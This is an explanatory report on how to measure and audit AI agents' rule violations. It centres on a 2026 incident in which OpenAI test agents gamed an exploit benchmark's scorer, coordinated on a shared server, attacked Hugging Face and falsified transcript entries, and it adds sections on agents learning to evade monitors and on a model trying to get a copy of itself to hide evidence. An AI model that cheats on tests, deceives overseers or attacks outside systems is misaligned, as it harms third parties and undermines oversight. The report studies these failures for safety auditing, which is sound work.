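KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of Australian government websites like those by OpenAI's agents. How reassuring this is depends on how many such breaches the search would have caught. Reports from affected organisations are not a dependable check either. At the same inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the Medicare breach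 might have gone undiscovered if his company had not reported it, Information Age writes.

AISI's review was small, but it covered all 122 runs. It both described what the agents did and reported how many runs the two offending models had made.

### Whether these are ordinary faults

Some evidence suggests that agents' violations are rare faults of the kind found in any large system. OpenAI's monitor raised few alerts, and recent models break fewer rules in the airline test. Banks misdirect payments and servers crash, but hardly anyone concludes that their average reliability is misleading. None of the studies described here compares agents with human staff or ordinary software doing the same work, so agents could turn out to be no worse.

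But a fault can be rare overall and common under particular conditions. In AISI's test, about one in five runs by Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action. The test conditions were unlike those of public products, but AISI says they had been common practice in testing advanced models. Someone who runs such tests needs to know the one-in-five figure, even if almost no agent elsewhere does anything similar.

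Unlike a crashing server, an agent can also hide what it has done. The agent in AISI's test altered its earlier activity after someone challenged it, and more than half of METR's incidents involved deception. If agents successfully conceal some violations, the measured rate will be too low, and the error will be largest for the agents that conceal the most. Faults can also spread from one run to another, as they did when later agents used the accounts left on GitHub, so losses from connected runs do not average out as they would if the faults were independent.

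Engineers who build large systems do not rely on a single fault rate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that certification in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing requires systems to behave consistently and to limit the damage when they fail. If AI agents have the same kinds of fault as other large systems, that is a reason to break down their failures too.

### Missing data from customers

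The evidence is weakest for agents that customers use. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. But these single incidents do not show how often the same agents failed at similar tasks for other customers, or whether certain permissions made failure more likely.

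Answering those questions would require the number of runs and violations for each type of task, configuration and group of users, and the share of runs that a person or monitor had checked. Without that share, a group with few known violations may look safe because it had few of its runs checked. None of the studies above has this data. The airline results come from simulated customers, AISI gave its agents unusual freedom, and the Medicare breach happened during an evaluation. Anthropic's published usage data covers real customers, but the company often could not link their agents' actions into whole runs.

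Even a company with good logs would have trouble measuring an agent's consistency from them. Rabanser and colleagues could give an agent the same task five times, but a real complaint usually arrives once, with its own wording and order history. The company would have to group similar complaints, or replay old ones in a copy of its systems where a second refund costs nothing.

Companies also have reasons not to publish their logs, which may contain customers' data and trade secrets. Test tasks can stop being useful if they are published and end up in training data for new models. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. A table of runs and violations by task type and permissions would reveal less than the logs, although a company might have to merge very small groups to avoid identifying individual customers.

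## What did the records of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack show that a score could not?

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers read the kind of transcripts that companies usually keep private. The agents were taking an internal hacking test, not working for customers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces how a small share of the agents came to attack another company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

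### From a hacking test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on such tasks, using several models, and let many run for days. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all downloaded software packages through one shared server, where an agent could leave short texts that the others could read.

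On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help on the server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the messages were about ways to cheat. Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer. Some thought that private data on Hugging Face might reveal how it worked.

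On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of other agents joined in. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face locked out the last of them on 13 July. At least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

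### What the score would have recorded

An ExploitGym score is based on how many tasks the agents solved. In OpenAI's version, the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct. The agents spent days trying to defeat a transcript check that did not exist, when they could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated. The score therefore could not show whether an agent that passed had broken in as intended or cheated, or whether one that failed had tried honestly and given up or spent two days attacking Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine what the agents finally submitted, so it is unclear how much cheating raised the scores, if at all.

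The score also does not distinguish tasks that were unintentionally impossible from the others. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent given one of these programs could only fail or cheat, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

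An impossible task was not enough on its own to make an agent use the message board. If OpenAI started only 10,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, at least 3,000 got an impossible task, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. If it started more agents, the share that used the board was even smaller.

The transcripts also contain decisions that no score would show. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for that reason. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to.

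### How large a share diverged

The exact share of agents that misbehaved is unknown because OpenAI did not let the investigators publish some quantities, which it regards as trade secrets. The total of "tens of thousands" could mean anything from 10,000 to almost 100,000 agents. The 1,200 agents on the message board were between about 1% and 12% of that total, and the 700 attackers were between 0.7% and 7%. The attackers' share is much higher among only the agents that had contact with the board.

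| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents started | Tens of thousands | 0.7% to 7% |
| All agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents already on the board for at least four hours when the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

Some of the early agents on the board ran out of time before 11 July and had no chance to join, which helps explain why the share is 58% in the second row and over 90% in the third. The third-row figure may include agents that took part only briefly. Still, someone who wants to know what an agent does after it finds other agents planning an attack needs that figure, which can't be worked out from the overall rate.

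The attack was also concentrated in one model. About 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model" and did not intend to release. Most or all of the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. A pooled score for the whole test would not show this concentration.

But the 95% is a share of the attackers, not a violation rate, so it does not prove that the internal model was more likely to attack. If 95% of all the agents OpenAI started ran the internal model, agents of both models joined at the same rate. Comparing the models would require knowing how many agents OpenAI started with each and how long each agent was allowed to run, since an agent that runs for days has more chances to find the board.

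### When agents influence one another

After one agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, the share of agents on the board that were attacking the company rose rapidly from about 20% to more than 90%. Some transcripts show the discovery's influence directly. One agent read about it, abandoned a project aimed at the scorer and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. Another agent, which had been handing out work on the cheating projects, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent.

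Agents sometimes restrained one another too. In one case, two agents were using a hacked computer when one asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The other objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Some of the 533 agents might have attacked Hugging Face without any encouragement from other agents, because copies of one model that work on similar tasks are likely to have similar ideas even if they never communicate. For example, some agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that started the main board did not know about it. Agents had also exchanged messages through the package server in June, before OpenAI replaced it with a copy that contained none of their messages.

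The agents' stated reasons don't show whether they influenced each other or shared the same tendencies. An AI model sorted the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, sometimes giving an agent more than one label. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having received an assignment or dividing up work, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Separating influence from shared tendencies would require running the same agents with and without a message board.

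Whatever the mix of causes, these runs were not independent, because hundreds of outcomes depended on the discovery of a way to read Hugging Face's files. If no agent had found one, the attack rate might have been close to zero instead of 58% (700 of 1,200 agents). The runs therefore provide far less information about how often such attacks happen than 1,200 separate tests would, and the margin of error of about 3 percentage points that would apply to independent runs is too small here.

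The attack rate can also depend on how many agents run at once. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into an outside system, and 90% of agents use one that another agent shares. An agent working alone attacks in 0.1% of runs. If 1,000 agents can communicate, the chance that at least one finds a way in is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and the expected share of attackers is about 57%. A developer that tested its agents one at a time would correctly measure 0.1% but underestimate the rate in the larger group by a factor of more than 500.

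In this example, no agents would attack in 37% of the groups of 1,000, and about 900 would attack in each of the others, so no group would have an attack rate near the 57% average. Repeating the whole test with separate groups would reveal this split, but testing more agents in the same group would not.

### Transcripts chosen by signs of an attack

Wijk and colleagues spent about six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts on the first visit and added about 200 more at their request. OpenAI had found these transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the security flaws used in the attack.

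Transcripts found by searching for attacks can show how an attack unfolded, but not how often agents attack. If nearly every transcript contained an attack, that would only mean the search had worked.

It is also hard to identify causes from the attackers' transcripts alone. Suppose 90% of the attackers had impossible tasks. There would be a strong link between impossible tasks and attacks if only 30% of the other agents had them, but no link if 90% did. An auditor with only the attackers' transcripts cannot tell which is true.

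The set of 285 transcripts was also far from complete. The investigators had a copy of the entire message board, so on their second visit they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, but the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in the set. OpenAI later traced six of the 15. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and the results suggested that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

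### A second search and a check of its coverage

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location on the package server, whether or not the agent had attacked anyone. It found 1,196, of which 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This set partly overlapped with the old one, and together they contained about 1,300.

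The investigators again drew 100 messages at random. An AI model found the exact action that had posted each of 93 messages, matched another six to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not trace the last one. The investigators concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample is small but supports this reasonably well. If the true share were only 95%, the chance of finding at most one untraceable message in 100 would be about 4%.

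This check was possible because the messages were stored separately from the transcripts. If a transcript was missing, the agent's messages were still on the board, and a random sample of messages would probably include some of them. Comparing the transcripts only with one another would not have revealed the gap in the first set.

The investigators had a transcript from nearly every agent, but the transcripts did not record everything those agents did. Some ended early, and others lost material when an agent's computing environment crashed and restarted. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

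The check also covered only one message board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the package server, but agents also shared files through outside services. The second search selected agents that had used the board, so its results can give a rate for those agents but not for all the agents that OpenAI started, and they include no comparison group of agents that never found the board.

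The larger set still helped the investigators correct mistakes about what had happened. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was part of the name of the agent that had assigned much of the work. They had thought it referred to a stage of a project. They also learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries.

### Reading with the help of AI

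Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so three people could not read them all in six days. Instead, they had GPT-5.6 Sol search the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour, including attacks on Hugging Face and attempts to deceive people. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, and produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

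The AI analysts made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked by the investigators to review that case, suggested that the original account might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

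Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. This bias would matter most for findings about motives and deception, such as that agents rarely tried to hide their actions from people. The number of agents on the board is more dependable because it comes from a plain text search. The figure of 700 attackers falls between the two. It relies on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, but an attack on a named company is easier to recognise than a motive.

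GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks future investigators probably will. The team says it used AI because reading the material by hand would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

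### The terms of access

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. The investigators could not examine earlier incidents during training or the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. Their remit also excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

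Shortly before the investigation began, METR had set out what outside investigators need after a serious incident. According to The Decoder, this includes the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. Wijk and his colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and eventually received nearly complete transcripts for the agents on the board. But they did not investigate the internal model's training, and they could not run the model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access, even for its own researchers. They could therefore reconstruct what the agents did, but not test why agents running this model joined so readily or whether they would do so in other circumstances.

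The Indian Express criticises OpenAI for dictating the terms and letting the researchers into its offices for only a few days, and concludes that the full story may not have come out. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in. Wijk and colleagues credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice, sharing more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and answering their questions openly. They took no payment, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes a removal.

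They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage AI companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions while writing, editing and negotiating what to remove. Better access would not have resolved this conflict. They stand by their conclusions, but the public cannot check those conclusions against the transcripts, which remain with OpenAI.

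## What happens to individual cases when a safety rate becomes a target?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a good score without doing the hacking task they had been given. People whose jobs depend on a number sometimes do much the same. When a company promises to halve its agent's violation rate, its staff can meet the target by improving the agent's behaviour or by changing which cases count.

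### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said at a conference of Australia's central bank that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had set targets for the money supply because past data linked it to the rest of the economy. Shocks such as the jump in oil prices would have weakened these links anyway, but the links seemed to break down most for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart meant the remark as a throwaway joke, but economists now call it Goodhart's law.

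In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that when people base decisions on a number, others come under pressure to corrupt it, and the activity it measures suffers too. He took his evidence seriously but acknowledged that most of it was anecdotal.

Goodhart's law implies that an AI agent's violation rate may stop tracking harm once a company makes it a target. Campbell's law also implies that customers may get worse treatment as a result.

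### Four ways to halve a violation rate

Suppose the online shop's agent pays refunds above its $100 limit in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the managers promise to cut the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. The staff could reach this target in four ways besides making the agent more reliable in general.

They could reclassify cases, for example by relabelling 50 of the excessive refunds as "goodwill payments". Campbell reports that American police departments downgraded crimes to less serious categories during President Nixon's crackdown on crime.

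A team judged by its agent's safety rate could improve the rate by changing the denominator. If the agent has 10,000 runs and also sends 10,000 routine delivery notices, counting each notice as a run doubles the total. Some police departments whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved shrank the total instead. They recorded complaints only after solving the crimes, which kept unsolved crimes out of the count.

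People trying to meet a target for a safety rate could concentrate on cases near the threshold. Suppose 100 refunds exceed a $100 limit, 50 of them by $5 and 50 by $400. An instruction to round small excesses down to $100 would eliminate half of the violations but reduce the total overpayment only from $20,250 to $20,000. Campbell describes an employment office where managers rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff focused on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

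Finally, they could neglect outcomes the rate does not count. If they make the agent more reluctant to pay, it might issue only 50 excessive refunds but turn away 200 customers who are owed money. Campbell's example is a Soviet nail factory that made only its largest nails because its target was set by total weight.

| | Reported violations | Reported runs | Reported rate | Actual excessive refunds | Refunds wrongly refused |
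|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0 |
| Reclassifying cases | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 0 |
| Changing the denominator | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | 0 |
| Working near the threshold | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 0 |
| Neglecting uncounted harm | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 200 |

An auditor needs different records to detect each of these. She could find the relabelled refunds in the original payment records, and the delivery notices in a list of what the shop counts as a run. She needs the amount of each refund to see that only the $5 excesses have gone. The wrongly refused customers appear only in runs without a recorded violation, so she would miss them if she read only the flagged transcripts.

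### Ambulances and the eight-minute limit

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how England's public health service responded to targets. From 2001, the government published a star rating for each hospital and ambulance service, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of those that did badly risked losing their jobs.

One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, before the ratings, some services managed only 40%. By the end of 2002–03, even the worst reported nearly 70%. But inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes.

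The alterations were visible in the individual response times. In unaltered records, the number of calls declined gradually as response times grew longer. In altered records, the number spiked at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly longer times as under eight. An auditor could look for a similar spike just under $100 in the refund agent's payments, which may mean the agent is splitting larger refunds to avoid asking for approval.

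Ambulance services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of their emergency calls as life-threatening. Bevan and Hood treat this as a problem of definition, so the range does not prove that anyone manipulated the denominator. But some patients in urgent need got lower priority than less serious cases classed as life-threatening. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, where it was easier to arrive on time.

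The worst documented harm occurred at a hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Other hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of treating them within the four-hour limit.

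In the investigations that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations appeared to have gamed a target. Nobody checked the data systematically, so the overall share is unknown. Patients could also learn little from the ratings about some kinds of care. For example, hospitals with more stars did not provide better adult intensive care.

### Evidence that the targets worked

Despite the gaming, patients probably did get treatment sooner. Official figures show that in March 2003 almost no one in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. In *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) treated the difference between England and Scotland as a natural experiment. They found that the policy reduced waiting times,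 as the health economics organisation OHE recounts in *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve, as people did about long hospital waits.

Patient surveys provide a check on the official figures for emergency departments. Officially, the share of patients who spent less than four hours there rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05. In the surveys, it rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The periods do not match exactly, and patients may misremember how long they waited. Both sources still show an improvement, but the official one is more than twice as large. National auditors also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

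The targets therefore seem to have helped many patients while harming some whose care did not count towards them. A target for violations could similarly make most of an AI agent's runs safer but worsen its treatment of particular customers.

### Different judges, different outcomes

Uneven treatment can occur without gaming. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. In the Miami court, judges granted asylum to 30% of Colombian applicants on average, but one judge granted it to 5% of the Colombians he heard and another to 88%. Half of the court's judges had grant rates for Colombians below 15% or above 45%.

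The court assigned nearly all cases to judges at random, so differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain such a gap. Judges outside Miami also differed widely. In Los Angeles, one judge granted asylum to 9% of 117 Chinese applicants, while another granted it to 81% of 118. An audit would need a statistical test to separate smaller gaps from chance.

The asylum data shows variation in grant rates, but not gaming of the kind found in the English health data. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues do not claim that judges altered records or selected cases to reach a particular grant rate. They also caution that an unusual rate does not make a judge's decisions wrong, because the judges closer to the average could be deciding unfairly.

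"Refugee Roulette", a study of US asylum decisions, does not recommend quotas. If every Miami judge had to grant asylum to 30% of Colombian applicants, the court would look consistent. But the judge who granted 88% might meet the quota by rejecting genuine refugees, and the one who granted 5% might meet it by accepting weak claims. Similarly, a company could force all its AI agents to refuse the same share of refund requests without making any of them better at telling valid requests from invalid ones.

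### One model with three scores

How testers classify cases can also greatly change an AI model's score. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test contains more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

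GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

METR estimated one model's time horizon in three ways from the same set of runs, changing only how it treated those in which the model cheated. Counting the cheating runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

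METR's three estimates measure capability rather than safety. Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a loophole. Discarding it changes the denominator, and here it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, but it published them all, which lets readers see how much the treatment of cheating runs changes the result.

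### Millions of banned accounts

Some AI developers publish how often they act against users who break their rules. These totals concern people's use of AI rather than violations by agents, but they raise the same questions about individual cases. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million from the previous six months.

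The increase could be due to more abuse, better detection, stricter enforcement or a few groups creating huge numbers of fake accounts. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason. It tells users that it bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and signing up from a country it does not serve. Someone who tried to get help with a weapon and someone who signed up from an unsupported country can each add one to the same total.

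Anthropic's stated grounds for action have also changed. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, mentions only violations of the company's usage policy. The 2026 reports also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. If the company began counting more kinds of ban, the older and newer totals are not comparable. But the wording is the same in both 2026 reports, so this change does not explain the latest increase.

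In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans, or about 4%, for the second half of 2024. The share may have risen because the company made more mistakes, because it reviewed appeals more generously or because different kinds of users appealed.

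The totals also do not show how many bans were wrong. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 mistaken bans. If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate that Anthropic overturned appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. The true number could lie outside this range, for instance if reviewers rejected many valid appeals. People with fake accounts may rarely appeal, but some people with genuine accounts may not appeal either.

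Anthropic could narrow the range by having staff review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. It could also publish the number of bans, appeals and reversals for each ban reason. It already gives more detail about its reports of child sexual abuse material and exploitation. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known material.

A target could make these figures less informative. A developer that wanted fewer reversals could make its bans more accurate, but it could also reject more appeals or make the appeal form harder to find. Each change would reduce the number of reversals, but only more accurate bans would benefit users.

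### Training an agent against its monitor

Training can corrupt a safety metric even if nobody intends to mislead. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of 10,000 runs and a monitor catches 80 of them, so the measured violation rate is 0.8%. The developer then trains the agent with a penalty for every flagged run. Afterwards, the monitor flags 8 violations in 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.08%.

The agent may now commit 10 violations, of which the monitor still catches 80%. Or it may still commit 100, but have learned to do so in ways the monitor misses 92% of the time. In both cases the monitor catches 8, so the measured rate and the penalty are the same. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs evidence that wasn't used in training, such as a careful human review of randomly chosen runs.

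If developers penalise a model for writing down plans to cheat, it may stop writing them down but keep cheating. For this reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out while it works. METR was even somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies.

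METR might become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. It notes that in incidents OpenAI had shared with it, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR's concern rests on an argument rather than an experiment, and a later model could simply be better behaved. METR adds that tests before release cannot settle the question, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

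Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Tests on old records show that a statistical check of death rates would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think he would probably have kept his patients' deaths below the threshold if he had known it. A monitor that works well on old transcripts could likewise fail on an agent trained against it.

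A developer can also bias a safety rate by choosing which version of an agent to release. Suppose it trains 20 versions, each of which breaks a rule in 1% of runs. It tests each version in 1,000 runs and releases the one with the fewest violations. There is about a 75% chance that this version had five or fewer violations, for a reported rate of 0.5% or less. Customers would still face a rate of 1%, because the released version did better only by chance. A fresh test of that version would correct the bias, unless the developer keeps trying new versions until one passes.

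Some uncertainty about what auditors will check can make gaming harder. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are switched on or at what speed they trigger. A developer could similarly publish its rules and how it selects runs for audit, but keep secret which runs it will select and keep at least one monitor out of training. Campbell recommends outside scrutiny. In Texarkana, on the Texas–Arkansas border, schools paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the pupils answers to questions on the final test.

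## How many runs must an audit examine, and how should it choose them?

An auditor who cannot read every transcript has to decide how many to read and which ones. Financial auditors have long had the same problem with invoices and payments. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, took effect in 1983. It allows auditors to accept some uncertainty because checking every item is seldom worth the cost.

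### The chance of finding a violation

Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in a share *p* of its runs, and an auditor picks *n* runs at random. Each run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an auditor needs enough runs for (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs, to fall to 0.05. That takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) runs, where *p* is the behaviour's true rate per run. She needs 2,995 runs if the rate is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. For a 99% chance at the 0.1% rate, she needs 4,603.

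The total number of runs has little effect on how many an audit must sample, unless the sample is a large share of the total. A random sample of 2,995 runs works about as well for an agent that completed 100 million runs as for one that completed 100,000. *AS 2315* likewise states that population size has virtually no effect on the sample size auditors need, unless the population is very small.

Many published tests are too small to find rare violations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight public sets of test questions for AI models. Seven had at least the 299 questions needed to detect a harm rate of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, had too few to detect a rate of 0.1%.

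The auditor can save work by sampling only runs in which the violation could have happened. If she reads only runs with a refund request, where the agent's violation rate was 5% instead of 1%, she needs 59 runs instead of 299.

### What a clean sample rules out

If the auditor finds no violations, she can use the same formula to find how high the true rate could still be. The 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which all *n* runs would be clean only 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small rates, the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

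Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications at all. They give it for samples of more than 30. Smaller samples rule out very little. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which tested agents on office tasks, many tasks showed no damage in eight runs, but the 95% interval for each still reached 36.9%. With 16 clean runs, it reached 20.6%. (These intervals are two-sided, which makes their upper ends slightly higher than the limit used here.)

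The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* if the auditor finds one violation and 6.3/*n* if she finds two. In an example in *AS 2315*, an auditor who can tolerate errors in 5% of items and finds none in a sample of 60 may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high. This fits the figures above, since the rule of three gives a limit of 5% for no errors in 60 items, and two errors raise it to about 10%. A sample of 60 would be of little use to a shop that wants to know whether its agent deletes a database once in 10,000 runs.

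An upper limit on the violation rate can be far above the actual rate. If the shop budgets for 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs, it sets aside money for 300 violations in its next 100,000 runs, although there may be none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such caution can lead to worse decisions and recommends combining the sample with existing knowledge of the likely rate. This gives a more useful figure when the shop has good records of similar agents, but it depends on how relevant those records are.

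### Missed violations and repeated attempts

The calculations assume that the auditor recognises every violation she reads. The risk that she misses one is part of what financial auditors call nonsampling risk, which covers every source of error other than the choice of sample. *AS 2315* points out that an auditor can check every transaction and still miss a misstatement.

If a reviewer catches only a share *s* of the violations she reads, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this calculation to plan how many agent transcripts to read to find faulty tests. They assumed that a second look would remove false alarms. The table also applies their method to lower rates.

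| True violation rate | Runs needed if the reviewer catches every violation | Runs needed if she catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Reviewers may need to see an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour several times before they recognise it as a pattern. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that its reviewers will find any new kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. If a misbehaviour occurs in 0.1% of runs, an auditor needs about 15,700 runs for a 95% chance of sampling it at least ten times, which is about five times as many as for sampling it at least once.

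The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose the true violation rate is 1% and a company has to show 299 clean runs. A single sample has a 5% chance of being clean, but if the company may draw a new sample whenever one contains a violation, its chance of getting a clean one within ten attempts is 40%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that lets testers check results as they arrive and stop early. It warns that bounds designed for a fixed sample size generally lose their guarantee when testers do this.

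As Kaur notes, a clean result on test questions also does not establish an upper limit on harm to customers unless there is reason to think customers' requests resemble the test questions.

### Small groups

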